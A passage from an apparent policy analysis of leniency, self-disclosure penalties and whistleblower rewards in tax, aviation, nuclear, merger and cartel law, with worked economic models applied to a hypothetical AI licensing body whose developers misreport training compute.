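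Fulfilling the duty does not excuse a developer that lied at the start, since the same section separately forbids false statements. A disclosure required by the duty also would not count as voluntary under the Justice Department's rule, which excludes disclosures a company already had a duty to make.

Other bodies of law also penalise silence after an honest error. When American health-care providers discover that a government programme has overpaid them, they have 60 days to report and return the money. Clark Hill's *DOJ's 2026 Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that they may become liable for fraud if they keep it longer. In British tax law, an innocent error becomes careless if the taxpayer later discovers it and does not take reasonable steps to tell the tax authority.

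### Putting a price on intent

The British tax rules are the most precise about how large the penalty for a lie should be once the person who told it has corrected it. Schedule 24 to the Finance Act 2007 sets penalties for inaccurate returns as a percentage of the extra tax due. A taxpayer who took reasonable care pays no penalty. For everyone else, the percentage depends on intent and on whether the taxpayer came forward unprompted, meaning before they had reason to believe that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) had discovered the error or was about to.

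| Type of error | Unprompted disclosure | Prompted disclosure | No disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0–30% | 15–30% | 30% |
| Deliberate but not concealed | 20–70% | 35–70% | 70% |
| Deliberate and concealed | 30–100% | 50–100% | 100% |

These percentages apply to errors without an offshore element. They were still in force in 2025, when the government consulted on reforming the penalties.

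The size of the penalty within a range depends mainly on the quality of the taxpayer's disclosure. Under its guidance, HMRC gives up to 30 percent of the available reduction for telling it about the error, up to 40 percent for helping to work out the tax, and up to 30 percent for giving access to records.

Suppose a company deliberately leaves income off its return, takes no further steps to hide it, and underpays by £100,000. HMRC opens an inquiry and the company then confesses. It earns full marks for telling and for access but only half marks for helping, so it gets 80 percent of the available reduction. The range for a prompted disclosure runs from 70 percent down to 35, a span of 35 points:

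70 − (0.80 × 35) = 42 percent, or £42,000

If the company had made the same disclosure before HMRC showed any interest, the penalty would have been 30 percent, or £30,000. A perfect disclosure at that stage would have reduced it to £20,000, or to nothing if the error had been merely careless. In every case the company also owes the missing tax, plus interest.

Confession is much less attractive than the penalties alone suggest, because the company must also pay the missing tax. Ignoring interest, a perfect unprompted confession costs this company £120,000, while silence costs £170,000 if HMRC catches it and nothing otherwise. A company that cared only about money would confess only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 71 percent (120 ÷ 170). However, a company cannot lie and then confess without a penalty, because the scale sets a minimum of 20 percent for a deliberate error.

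A scale like this depends on distinguishing lies from mistakes, and HMRC has to prove that an error was deliberate. An AI licensing body would face the same difficulty with errors in compute figures.

American aviation programmes exclude deliberate false statements from leniency. The Federal Aviation Administration generally spares airlines a civil penalty for violations they report themselves, but only if the violation was inadvertent and the airline reported it before the agency learned of it. A related programme for pilots, mechanics and other employees expressly excludes intentional falsification, suspected crimes and cases involving drugs or alcohol.

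This exclusion makes sense for programmes that exist to collect information about safety errors. A pilot who misread an instrument can report the mistake without worrying that the agency will treat the report as a confession to something worse. But a licensing body that copied the exclusion would mostly receive reports of honest mistakes, such as miscounted compute, because developers that had deliberately hidden a training run would have no more reason to come forward than before.

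### What happens once the authority has relied on the statement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts more weight on whether it has relied on the false information. Its rules require licensees and applicants to give it information that is complete and accurate in all material respects. Under its enforcement policy, the agency generally takes no action over an error that the licensee promptly finds and corrects before the agency relies on the information or questions it. After that point, the agency normally takes some enforcement action, even if the licensee corrects the error. Officials also consider how easy the error was to detect, how quickly the licensee fixed it, and who found it. If a statement was accurate at first but later research proved it wrong, the agency does not normally cite a licensee that then updates it.

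A nuclear licence can take years to review, so applicants have plenty of time to find a mistake before the agency relies on it. If an AI licensing body approved training runs within weeks, the same test would give developers only weeks to correct their applications. That might encourage careful checking before approval, but a company that found a false figure eight months later would get no leniency under the test.

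European merger control treats reliance differently. Companies that want to merge must describe their businesses to the European Commission, which decides whether the deal would harm competition. When Facebook sought approval to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The Commission found that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it.

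In May 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading answers twice, on the notification form and in reply to a later question. Facebook said the errors were unintentional, but the Commission found it at least negligent. The Commission left its 2014 approval in place because it had also considered at the time what would happen if matching were possible, so the false answers had not changed the outcome. It reduced the fine because Facebook admitted the infringement and cooperated, although by then Facebook had nothing left to reveal.

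A company can also be fined even if it corrects the record before the decision. In January 2017 General Electric told the Commission that it had no more powerful offshore wind turbine in development. The Commission learned from another company that General Electric was already offering one to customers. General Electric withdrew its filing and submitted a corrected one, and the Commission approved its merger based on accurate information. Two years later the Commission fined General Electric €52 million for the original statement.

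In both cases the Commission punished the false answer without having to show that it had affected the decision. Whether the Commission relied on the answer matters more in deciding if an approval should stand, since EU law allows it to revoke a merger clearance based on incorrect information for which one of the companies is responsible. An AI licensing body could likewise waive or reduce the penalty for a corrected compute figure but still reconsider the licence, and have inspectors test the finished model before the developer may keep using it.

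The fines may be too small to deter. Facebook's fine was well under 1 percent of the roughly $19 billion it had agreed to pay for WhatsApp. A developer might think a fine on that scale worth paying for a lead of several months over its rivals.

### Telling the whole story

Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover three times its loss, plus further penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but not an honest mistake. A court may reduce the damages to twice the loss if the offender cooperates fully and gives officials all the information it has within 30 days of first obtaining it. The offender must also come forward before any legal action has begun and without knowing of an investigation.

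This is a modest reward for meeting so many conditions. Mondaq's *False Claims Act Settlement Illustrates Value Of Disclosure And Cooperation* notes that the Justice Department routinely settles these cases for double damages anyway. Since 2019 the department has offered lower multiples to companies that come forward, cooperate and fix the problem. In 2024 Consolidated Nuclear Security, a government contractor that had disclosed that it billed for hours its technicians had not worked, paid $18.4 million, about 1.1 times the $16.6 million of that sum that was restitution.

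On 22 October 2026, the Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services opened a six-month pilot for health-care companies, with a published range for payments of 1.25 to 1.6 times the government's loss. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ and HHS Launch Healthcare False Claims Act Self-Disclosure Pilot Program*, a company qualifies only if the government does not already know about the violation, and the multiple depends on factors such as how promptly the company reported and whether senior leaders were involved. For a $1 million loss, a company would pay $1.25 million to $1.6 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ And HHS Expand Healthcare Self-Disclosure With New Civil Pilot* (2026). Companies must report suspected crimes to prosecutors separately.

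The pilot may not be much more generous than earlier settlements. The National Law Review's *New DOJ-HHS Pilot Offers Health Care Companies a Limited-Time Path* puts most recent settlements after self-disclosure at 1.5 to 1.6 times the loss. A company at the top of the pilot's range would not pay a lower multiple, but the result would be more predictable and the company would not have to make factual admissions.

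Because the multiple never falls below 1.25, a company that overbills by $1 million and confesses the next day ends up at least $250,000 worse off than if it had billed honestly. It therefore cannot profit by lying first and confessing later. However, the formula works only when the loss can be measured, and the lead a developer gained from a concealed run is hard to quantify.

Companies in the pilot have until 22 April 2027 to describe all the relevant conduct, supply documents and certify that the account is true, and officials will not review a partial submission. The export rules are more lenient. If an exporter finds further violations in its review after the initial notice, BIS treats those as disclosed on the date of the notice too, as long as the full account arrives on time.

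That difference could determine whether the developer receives credit for disclosing its omitted run. Its compliance officer might find the understated compute figure first and need months to establish whether the company had left out anything else. Under the pilot's approach, the developer would have to wait to report until it knew everything, and an auditor might find the errors before then. Under the BIS approach, it could report the figure at once and still receive credit for the omitted run if it disclosed that run to the licensing body before the deadline.

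## Theory of a single firm deciding whether to confess

All of these rules affect the penalty a firm faces if it confesses, which the firm can compare with the penalty it is likely to face if it stays silent. Economists have modelled this comparison since at least the 1980s, often using polluting factories as the example. In the simplest models, nobody else can report first, as with a developer that lied on its own form.

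### When confession costs less than silence

Call the detection probability p, the full penalty F, and the reduced penalty for a firm that confesses r. Disclosure also has other costs, such as lawyers' fees, an internal investigation and lost customers. Call these c. A risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about how much it pays on average, confesses if

r + c ≤ pF

Kaplow and Shavell leave out c, so in their model a firm confesses whenever r is no more than pF.

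The same comparison affects the decision to offend. A firm that foresees both options will break the rule if its gain is at least as large as the cost of the cheaper one. Take the earlier example of a one-in-five chance of a $100 million penalty, so that pF is $20 million, and let disclosure cost another $4 million. If the authority asks for $15 million, confessing costs $19 million in all, and the only firms that offend because of the programme are those whose gain lies between $19 million and $20 million. If the authority asks for nothing, confessing costs $4 million, and that range widens to between $4 million and $20 million. Every violator confesses under both offers, so the amnesty leads to more violations without raising the share of violators who confess.

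A full amnesty weakens deterrence less when disclosure is expensive. If the disclosure cost c were $19 million, the authority could charge the firm at most $1 million and still get a confession, so waiving that amount would hardly weaken deterrence. If c were $25 million, the firm would not confess even with a full amnesty.

Kaplow and Shavell have another argument against setting r far below pF. In their model, an authority that did so could inspect fewer firms, letting p fall until pF was only just above r. The same firms would offend and they would still confess, but the authority would spend less on inspections.

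The savings can be large. Suppose an authority oversees 1,000 firms and inspects one in five, at $1 million per inspection. If 300 firms break the rule and confess, it needs to inspect only one in five of the other 700. This cuts inspections from 200 to 140 and saves $60 million, while the remaining firms face the same risk as before. But the authority must now process payments from all 300 violators, instead of the 60 or so it would have caught. On these figures, the programme saves money if each payment costs less than $250,000 to process. The cost should be well below that for a concealed run, but for trivial errors the paperwork could cost more than the inspections it replaces.

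The saving also depends on how the authority finds violations. Kaplow and Shavell point out that confessions save little when the authority posts someone to watch for violations, as with traffic police, because the watcher has to be there whether or not anyone confesses. The same would probably apply to permanent monitoring equipment in data centres.

Their basic model assumes that penalties cost the authority nothing and that inspections never fail. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of the field, describes a 1993 model by Malik that drops both assumptions. Malik found that an authority can audit firms less often when they have to report themselves, but must punish them more often. If punishment is expensive, self-reporting may not be worth requiring. Whether it is depends on the relative cost of audits and sanctions, the accuracy of the audits, and how much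 effort the authority wants from firms.

### Partial confessions and imperfect inspections

The developer with two false statements could admit one and hide the other. Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to several offences of different seriousness. Each firm reports one of these offences or none, and the authority decides how often to inspect firms that give each answer.

Suppose the heaviest possible penalty is 100, and the reduced penalty is 10 for a misstated compute figure and 40 for a concealed run. Their formula then gives these inspection rates:

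| What the firm reports | Inspection rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40/100 = 40% |
| A misstated figure | (40 − 10)/(100 − 10) = 33% |
| A concealed run | 0% |

A firm with a concealed run now expects to pay 40 whatever it says. If it reports nothing, it has a 40 percent chance of paying 100. If it admits only to a misstated figure, it pays 10 and has a one-in-three chance of paying the other 90, so it gains nothing by confessing to less than it did. But if the authority stopped inspecting firms that had admitted something, the firm could pay 10 and keep its run secret. A licensing body should therefore inspect developers that have confessed to something minor almost as often as those that have confessed to nothing.

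Inspections can also reach the wrong answer. Suppose the authority inspects 20 percent of firms, the full penalty is 100, and inspectors miss a quarter of real violations and wrongly find one at 5 percent of innocent firms. A guilty firm that stays silent then expects to pay

0.20 × 0.75 × 100 = 15

and an innocent firm expects to pay 1. Guilty firms will confess for 15, where perfect inspectors could have charged them 20. Deterrence falls slightly further, because an offence now costs only 14 more than obeying the rule.

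Now suppose the authority demands stronger proof before it punishes anyone. It misses half of the real violations but wrongly accuses only 1 percent of innocent firms. An innocent firm's expected penalty drops to 0.2, but the highest penalty that guilty firms will accept for confessing also drops, to 10. The stricter standard protects honest firms, but the authority has to inspect more often to keep the same deterrence. A body that had to prove that a developer lied about its compute, rather than miscounted it, would probably fail to prove many real lies, so developers that had lied would confess only if the penalty for confessing was low.

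Kaplow and Shavell note that if the scheme leads every guilty firm to confess, the only firms the authority punishes after an inspection are innocent ones that it wrongly found guilty.

### Violations that are hard to find

Real offenders often stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons for this. The discount may be too small, some offenders underestimate the risk or do not know they have broken a rule, and others know the authority is unlikely to find them. A licensing body could reduce ignorance by explaining its rules, but it would find it much harder to get well-hidden runs disclosed.

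Suppose the full penalty is 100, and the body has a 40 percent chance of detecting an understated run but only a 5 percent chance of detecting an omitted one. If confessing reduces the penalty to 35, developers that understated a run confess, but those that omitted one do not. If confessing reduces it to 4, both confess, but a developer that plans to understate its next run now expects a penalty of 4 instead of 40. If the reduced penalty is the same for everyone, the body either gets no confessions about the best-hidden runs or loses most of its deterrence against the rest.

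The body could charge just under 40 for an understated run and just under 5 for an omitted one. That would preserve what deterrence there is in both cases. But it would charge far less for hiding a whole run than for understating one, which governments might find hard to defend.

A low penalty for firms that confess may still be worthwhile if early reports prevent harm. Heyes gives the example of oil spills. If the penalty for a spill is too heavy, captains will keep quiet and hope that nobody traces the oil to their ship, which delays the clean-up. Suppose a hidden violation does 100 units of harm and one reported at once does 60. If an amnesty raises the number of violations from 10 to 15 but every offender reports at once, total harm falls from 1,000 to 900. If it raises the number to 17, total harm rises to 1,020.

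This argument is strongest for prompt reports. By the time the hypothetical developer considers confessing, it is too late for inspectors to watch the training. A penalty discount that shrinks with delay would reflect this better than a fixed one.

An authority might instead raise the penalty F to discourage silence, but firms can respond by hiding their violations better. Heyes describes an earlier model of his in which firms spend money to make themselves hard to inspect, for instance by setting up spotless dummy areas for inspectors to find. Heavier penalties or more frequent inspections can then lead to more pollution. If doubling the penalty from 100 to 200 prompts a developer to hide its runs so well that p falls from 0.20 to 0.08, its expected penalty drops from 20 to 16. In the model, thorough inspections work better than frequent ones because they reduce the benefit of hiding.

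A firm's assets also limit the penalty it can pay. Heyes cites evidence that some large American companies put their environmentally risky work into subsidiaries with few assets. A developer that trained its models through such a subsidiary could face a much smaller F than the one in the rules.

Not every firm makes these calculations. Heyes notes that when economists estimate how much firms report, their equations usually predict some reporting even with no enforcement, which suggests that some firms are simply honest. Such firms would correct their forms even without an amnesty, so a licensing body could not attribute every correction to the amnesty.

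### Fines that discourage reporting

*Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford, 1987) separates a violation from its concealment, whereas most of the models so far treat them as one offence with one penalty. In the model, a factory decides how much to pollute and how much to report. It pays a fine on any excess pollution it reports. If the authority catches it under-reporting, it also pays the fine on the unreported excess, plus a penalty for the false report.

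Harford found "a degree of conflict" between discouraging pollution and getting honest reports. When the fine is a fixed amount per unit of excess pollution, raising it makes a factory pollute less but generally hide more. Raising the penalty for false reports makes the factory report more honestly but does not change how much it pollutes. A factory that already reports some of its excess can always report one more unit and pay the fixed fine, so that fine alone determines how much pollution is worthwhile.

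If a licensing body charges a fixed amount per unit of excess compute, heavier penalties for lying might therefore produce more accurate forms without making developers train smaller models. The result does not cover a developer that admits no excess, for which the penalty for lying is part of the price of the extra compute.

Livernois and McKenna (1996) found in *Truth or Consequences?* that lower fines for breaking a pollution standard can lead more firms to comply with it. Under what they consider plausible conditions, the cheapest way to hold total pollution at a given level is to set the fine for non-compliance at zero.

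Heyes explains the mechanism with a pollution-control machine that stops working, by accident or because somebody unplugs it. A firm that reports the fault has to repair the machine. Suppose the repair costs 5, and a firm that says nothing has a one-in-ten chance of paying 100, so silence costs 10 on average. If the fine for a reported fault is 8, reporting costs 13, so the firm says nothing and keeps polluting. If there is no fine, reporting costs only 5, so the firm reports the fault and repairs the machine. Removing the fine for reported faults therefore leaves more machines working. Firms still face a penalty for hiding a fault, and without it they would have no reason to report.

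This is probably the best theoretical case for an amnesty, but it depends on the report ending the violation. A repaired machine stops polluting, whereas a developer that reports an omitted run still has the model and whatever its researchers have learned from it. For the analogy to work, the licensing body would have to restrict the model as soon as the developer reported the run. But a developer that expected to lose its model would take that loss into account when deciding whether to confess, and if the model was valuable, the loss might well exceed any fine.

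### Waiting for an informer

The probability of detection can jump after the offence, for instance when an engineer threatens to go to the licensing body. If the firm can still get a discount for confessing at that point, the body can lose most of its deterrence.

Suppose the full penalty is 100 and disclosure has no other costs. With probability 0.3 an informer appears, and the detection probability becomes 0.8. Otherwise it is 0.05. Without leniency, the expected penalty for lying is

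(0.3 × 0.8 × 100) + (0.7 × 0.05 × 100) = 24 + 3.5 = 27.5

Now let the developer confess for 10 after the informer appears. It will do so, because silence would then cost 80 on average. Before it lies, it expects to pay

(0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 0.05 × 100) = 3 + 3.5 = 6.5

Lying is now profitable for any developer who would gain between 6.5 and 27.5 from it. But the licensing body, which used to catch 80 percent of the developers with an informer, now hears from all of them, so the share of lies it learns of rises from 27.5 to 33.5 percent.

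The total number of lies matters more than that share. Suppose 100 developers have possible gains from lying that are spread evenly between 0 and 50. Without leniency, 45 of them lie. About 12 of those lies surface and 33 stay hidden. With leniency, 87 lie. About 29 of those lies surface, about 26 of them through confessions, and 58 stay hidden. The body could point to more than twice as many exposed lies as before, even though many more lies stayed hidden.

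If the body refuses any discount once an informer has appeared, the expected penalty goes back to 27.5. The body can still offer a discount before then. If this reduces the penalty to 25, a developer that has lied and does not yet know whether anyone will inform does better to confess at once. Every lie is then revealed, and lying is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 25.

That result is fragile, though, because if disclosure costs the developer another 3, confessing costs 28 in total and the developer stays silent. The body also has to refuse discounts to developers that confess after an informer appears. If they can still confess for 10 at that point, they will wait unless confessing early costs 6.5 or less.

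A total ban on late discounts may be stricter than necessary. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction when the police have little evidence and a small one when they already have a lot. Once the informer has appeared, the developer would still confess if the penalty were 78, because staying silent would cost it 80. With that penalty, the developer expects to pay 26.9 when it decides whether to lie, so lying is deterred almost as well as under a total ban, and the body still gets the late confessions. However, the body can charge the higher penalty only if it knows that the confession was prompted. If the engineer has threatened only a manager, the developer can present its confession as spontaneous.

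Disgorgement helps less here than it did against the firm that confessed the next day, because the developer loses its gain only if the lie surfaces, which happens 33.5 percent of the time. If G is the gain, lying pays when

G > 6.5 + 0.335G

which means any gain above about 9.8. Without leniency but with disgorgement, the developer would need a gain of about 37.9. So disgorgement raises the cost of lying under both rules, but the late discount still removes most of the deterrence.

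| Rule | Lying pays for gains above | Share of lies that surface |
|---|---|---|
| No leniency | 27.5 | 27.5% |
| Confess for 10 after an informer appears | 6.5 | 33.5% |
| Confess for 78 after an informer appears | 26.9 | 33.5% |
| Confess for 25, only before an informer appears | 25 | 100% |
| No leniency, gain disgorged | 37.9 | 27.5% |
| Confess for 10 after an informer appears, gain disgorged | 9.8 | 33.5% |

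Disgorgement can also stop firms from confessing early. A developer that has gained 40 would pay 65 if it confessed early, 25 plus the gain. Silence would cost it 38.5 on average, even if it also had to give up the gain when caught, so it would stay silent. The body would have to choose between a rule that deters more lies and one that uncovers more of them.

### Expecting another amnesty

Firms that expect an amnesty have less reason to tell the truth today, a problem that economists have studied mostly for taxes.

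Suppose a firm that lies has a 10 percent chance of paying 100 in the first year. If it gets through that year, it has a 20 percent chance of paying 100 later. Its expected penalty is

10 + (0.9 × 0.2 × 100) = 28

Now suppose the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the authority will announce a full amnesty at the end of the first year. The later part of its expected penalty halves from 18 to 9, and the total falls to 19. A firm that stands to gain 20 from lying would have told the truth before but now lies, even though the authority has not announced an amnesty and may never do so.

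The same expectation discourages firms from using a standing offer of leniency. Suppose the authority normally charges 15 to a firm that confesses. A firm facing an expected penalty of 28 will then confess today. But if it thinks an amnesty is 80 percent likely, its expected payment from staying silent falls to 13.6, so it waits. Rumours of an amnesty can therefore reduce confessions as well as increase lies.

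Firms will discount a promise that there will be only one amnesty, because they can foresee that the authority will be tempted to break it. A few years later, new lies will have accumulated, and it will be too late to deter them. Another amnesty would bring in information and save on inspections, while the damage to future honesty would be hard to see and might fall on a later administration. An authority that thinks only about its current cases will therefore be tempted to offer one. Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem. Firms that expect another amnesty also make the temptation stronger, because they hide more and so give an amnesty more to reveal.

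If the amnesty covers only statements made before its announcement, nobody can lie during the announcement period and claim forgiveness. This cut-off does not deter firms from lying afterwards in the hope of another amnesty with a later cut-off. Requiring a treaty amendment or a vote by member governments would make a second amnesty harder to grant, though governments that want information badly enough could still agree to one.

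The authority could also make forgiveness depend on each firm's record. Heyes describes a 1988 model by Harrington in which the authority forgives a firm's first detected violation but moves the firm into a group where another violation brings the maximum penalty. The firm must comply before it can return to the lenient group. A licensing body could treat a developer that had used the amnesty the same way. That would discourage repeated use while still letting each developer count on being forgiven once.

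A promise not to repeat an amnesty is easier to believe when the amnesty has a cause that is unlikely to recur. If a licensing body were about to introduce its first reliable audits of training compute, it could let developers correct old forms before the audits began. The audits would make false statements more likely to be detected, so developers would have more to lose by waiting and the body would have less need of another amnesty. But if the audits did not work, the body would be nearly as short of information as before, and developers would have good reason to expect another amnesty.

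## Theory and laboratory tests of a race to confess

Cartel members, unlike a firm that breaks a rule alone, also have to worry about one another. Spagnolo points out in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* that they have to coordinate and watch one another, so they inevitably collect evidence of each other's offences.

### Two firms and one offer of immunity

Suppose two firms, A and B, have fixed prices. The full fine is 100 each, and the authority has a 20 percent chance of convicting both without their help. If the cartel comes to light for any reason, each firm also loses 30 in future profits. The first firm to report pays no fine. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, as in the model that Blatter, Emons and Sticher (2014), in *Optimal Leniency Programs when Firms Have Cumulative and Asymmetric Evidence*, use. Firm A then expects to lose:

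| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 0.20 × 130 = 26 | 130 |
| A reports | 30 | 50 + 30 = 80 |

If A is sure that B will stay silent, A stays silent too, because silence costs it 26 and reporting costs 30. A lone offender with the same figures would also stay silent, even under a full amnesty. But A can't be sure. If q is the chance that B reports, A's expected cost is 26 + 104q if it stays silent and 30 + 50q if it reports. Reporting is cheaper once q is above 4/54, or about 7 percent. B makes the same calculation, so even a small doubt on either side can end the cartel.

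Leniency therefore works in two ways. It reduces the penalty for confessing, which gives even a firm that fully trusts its partners more reason to confess. It also starts a race among firms that don't fully trust their partners. In the example, the lower penalty isn't enough to make a firm confess unless the race is added. Harrington and Chang (2012), in *Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program*, separate the two effects by setting a higher penalty when every member applies than when a firm applies alone. With three members and full immunity for one of them, each expects to pay two-thirds of the fine if all three apply.

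The first-in rule matters because it makes waiting dangerous. If the authority forgave every firm that confessed, A could wait and confess only after B reported. Waiting would cost A 26 if B stayed silent and 30 if B reported, so A would have no reason to go first.

A cloud provider that knowingly helped a developer hide a training run could be in B's position, if the licensing body could penalise it too. A provider that had merely rented out the machines would have no penalty to escape, so it would need another reason to inform on the developer.

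### Unequal evidence

Blatter and colleagues found that the race can fail when one firm has much better evidence than the other. Suppose the authority's own work gives it a 10 percent chance of a conviction. A's evidence alone would give a 20 percent chance and B's an 80 percent chance. If only A reports, the chance of conviction is

1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28 percent

and if both report, it is

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2) = about 86 percent

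Ignoring lost profits, if B expects A to report, B expects to pay 28 if it stays silent and about 43 if it reports too. Reporting gives B an even chance of immunity but makes a conviction far more likely. The firm with the best evidence therefore withholds it.

The authority can fix this by requiring a minimum standard of evidence that only B can meet. B is then certain of immunity if it reports, and the chance of conviction rises to 82 percent. A marker reserves an applicant's place in line. The second firm then learns that it is too late, so the authority usually gets evidence from only one firm. The marker still helps in this example because B is first half of the time. When firms have similar evidence, a marker can deprive the authority of a second confession.

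A developer would usually have the training logs for a concealed run, while its cloud provider might have little more than invoices and power records. If the first to report received full immunity, the provider could get immunity with evidence too weak to establish the size of the run, and the developer might then say nothing.

### Breaking the agreement between offenders

Cartel members can't enforce their agreement in court, so a cartel lasts only while each member gains more by keeping the agreement than by cheating. Spagnolo argues that leniency lets an authority break this condition with much lower penalties than it would need to make the cartel unprofitable.

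Suppose continued collusion is worth 50 to a cartel member before any fine, while secretly undercutting its partners would earn it 35 and cause the cartel to collapse. Without leniency, the member faces the same expected fine f either way, so it compares 50 − f with 35 − f and stays loyal however large the fine is. To deter it from joining, the authority would need an expected fine above 50.

With immunity for the first to report, the member can undercut its partners and report them on the same day, which leaves it with the full 35. It now cheats whenever

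50 − f < 35

so an expected fine above 15 is enough. If the authority also pays the first reporter a reward of 10, the necessary fine falls to 5. Spagnolo favours giving all the benefits to the first reporter, because this sets each member's interest most sharply against the group's. He says openly that he has strong views on the subject and does not claim to be objective.

Rewards could tempt firms to form a cartel just to report it. The group can't profit from this if the reward is no larger than the fines the other members pay, although one member could still profit by luring the others into a cartel and then reporting them.

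A developer that lied on its own form has no agreement with other firms that leniency could undermine. Leniency can still reduce the developer's penalty for confessing, but it loses the additional deterrence that comes from undermining agreements, which is the main reason economists expect cartel leniency to work when fines are modest.

### How leniency can help a cartel

Motta and Polo (2003) showed that leniency can also make collusion cheaper. Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2021) explain in *The Leniency Rule Revisited* that the option of confessing reduces the fine a cartel member expects to pay.

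Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the authority opens an investigation and, if it does, a 70 percent chance that it convicts both members of a cartel. With a fine of 100, each expects to pay 21. Now let the first member to confess after the investigation opens go free. Both rush to confess and each has an even chance of being first, so each expects to pay

0.30 × 50 = 15

When the authority offers leniency, it wins every case it opens, but the expected penalty for joining a cartel falls. The lower penalty matters most when members trust each other until investigators arrive. If the offer makes them doubt each other earlier, the cartel may collapse before an investigation begins.

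Members can also use leniency as a threat, by promising to report anyone who undercuts the agreed price. The threat has limited force, though, because a member that plans to cheat can report first.

Harrington and Chang add the authority's workload to the analysis. In their model, cartels form and collapse across many industries, and the authority has limited staff. To convict a cartel that nobody reports, the authority must hear of it, take up the case and win. Leniency cases take staff away from this work. If leniency cases take as much work as other cases and penalties are low, the leniency programme increases the number of cartels. It reduces the number if leniency cases take little work, or if enforcement was very weak to begin with.

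The effect also differs between industries. Leniency weakens unstable cartels, because their members worry mostly about a partner confessing first. Members of stable cartels worry mostly about the authority, so these cartels can last longer if leniency cases keep its staff busy. A licensing body could face a similar problem if hundreds of corrected compute figures occupied its inspectors while the most disciplined developers kept their runs hidden.

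Harrington and Chang conclude that the number of leniency applications is a poor measure of a program's success. A program can deter cartels without receiving any applications, and cartels can become more common even while it receives many.

### A race inside one firm

In *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, Angelucci and Han (2015) model a firm with no partners, only one employer and one employee. The employee can do something that benefits him but harms the firm and the public, such as skipping a safety procedure. The employer can write a contract that prevents this, or tolerate it if prevention costs too much. The authority audits some of the firms that have accidents.

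Angelucci and Han recommend different terms depending on who reports:

| Who reports | Employer's penalty | Employee's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Employee confesses | Partly reduced | Below what he would expect to pay by staying silent; zero if he is indifferent to risk |
| Employer reports the employee | Partly reduced | Full |

Angelucci and Han find that letting the employee off lightly can increase deterrence overall, even though it makes misconduct more tempting to him. An employer that tolerates misconduct must either pay for the employee's silence or accept a corporate penalty when he confesses, so it has more reason to prevent misconduct. The employer gets only a partial discount on its penalty because full forgiveness would remove that pressure.

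In practice, company programmes in the United States and Europe often also protect the employees involved, and separate programmes for employees are rare. Employees have less reason to confess before their company does if its confession also protects them.

The model fits some false licence statements better than others. An engineer who made up a compute figure to save time has harmed the employer, much as in the model. The model fits less well if the board ordered the false figure, because the firm then benefited from the lie and the employee's main choice is whether to expose it.

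Rewards for whistleblowers make that choice more attractive. Suppose ten employees know about a concealed run, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = about 40 percent

If a reward doubles each employee's chance of informing to 10 percent, the chance that at least one informs rises to about 65 percent. In the earlier example of a firm waiting for an informer, the probability of detection was 80 percent with an informer and 5 percent without one. With a full penalty of 100, the reward therefore raises the firm's expected penalty from about 35 to about 54. The licensing body could then set a higher penalty for an early confession and still receive one. The true effect could be smaller because employees talk to one another and may all stay loyal or all become willing to inform together.

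### Rewards in the United States

Under a program the Justice Department's Antitrust Division began in July 2025, a whistleblower can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money the government collects, provided it collects at least $1 million. Foley & Lardner's *Department Of Justice Launches Program To Reward Antitrust Whistleblowers* (2025) estimates that a cartel affecting $20 million of sales could lead to a fine of $4 million to $8 million, and therefore a reward of $600,000 to $2.4 million.

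The Antitrust Division made its first whistleblower award in January 2026, paying $1 million for a tip about rigged bids. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ’s Antitrust Division Makes First-Ever Whistleblower Award* (2026), the award came from a case against EBLOCK, an online auction platform for used vehicles, which agreed to a $3.28 million fine. EBLOCK had bought a company whose staff were rigging bids and did not stop them immediately. The conspirators had developed software that placed fake bids in the names of real car dealers.

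The National Law Review's *Government Contractors Beware* (2026) reports that by June the Division was describing a "surge" of leads. This is the Division's description of its own programme, and a lead may not result in a case.

The Postal Service pays the programme's rewards under its own statute, so the violation has to affect the Postal Service in some way. Mondaq's *DOJ's New Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* adds that officers, directors and auditors who learn of misconduct through their jobs generally do not qualify until 120 days after the company learns of it. The board might therefore have about four months before the compliance officer who found the hypothetical developer's false statements could compete for a reward. Whistleblowers who took part in the cartel also take a risk, because they do not get the protections of leniency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Antitrust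 Division Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program*.

An employee and a company do not always have to compete. The law firm Axinn explains that an employee who reports a cartel internally can still earn a reward after the company has reported it, if the employee's information prompted the company's investigation and the employee also tells the department in time.

This arrangement works for cartels because the government can fund the reward from the fines that the other members still pay. If a lone developer confessed and received a full amnesty, there would be no fine to share. A licensing body that wanted to offer both amnesty and rewards would have to pay whistleblowers from another source.

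On 20 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a programme that relies less on fines. It pays $10,000 to $30,000 for tips about health-care fraud and fraud on certain government programmes, and it pays when prosecutors bring charges, which may be years before any fine. Whistleblowers can still qualify for larger rewards later. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026) reports that the programme has $25 million in funding and an initial term of three years. It says that people who meaningfully took part in the crime cannot claim a reward, although the department can make exceptions for those who were plainly among the least culpable.

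Even this programme depends on criminal charges, so a tip might earn nothing if the department declined to charge anyone. The sums are also small. Losing a job could cost a senior AI engineer far more than $30,000, so the engineer would probably need a much larger reward or a strong sense of duty to come forward.

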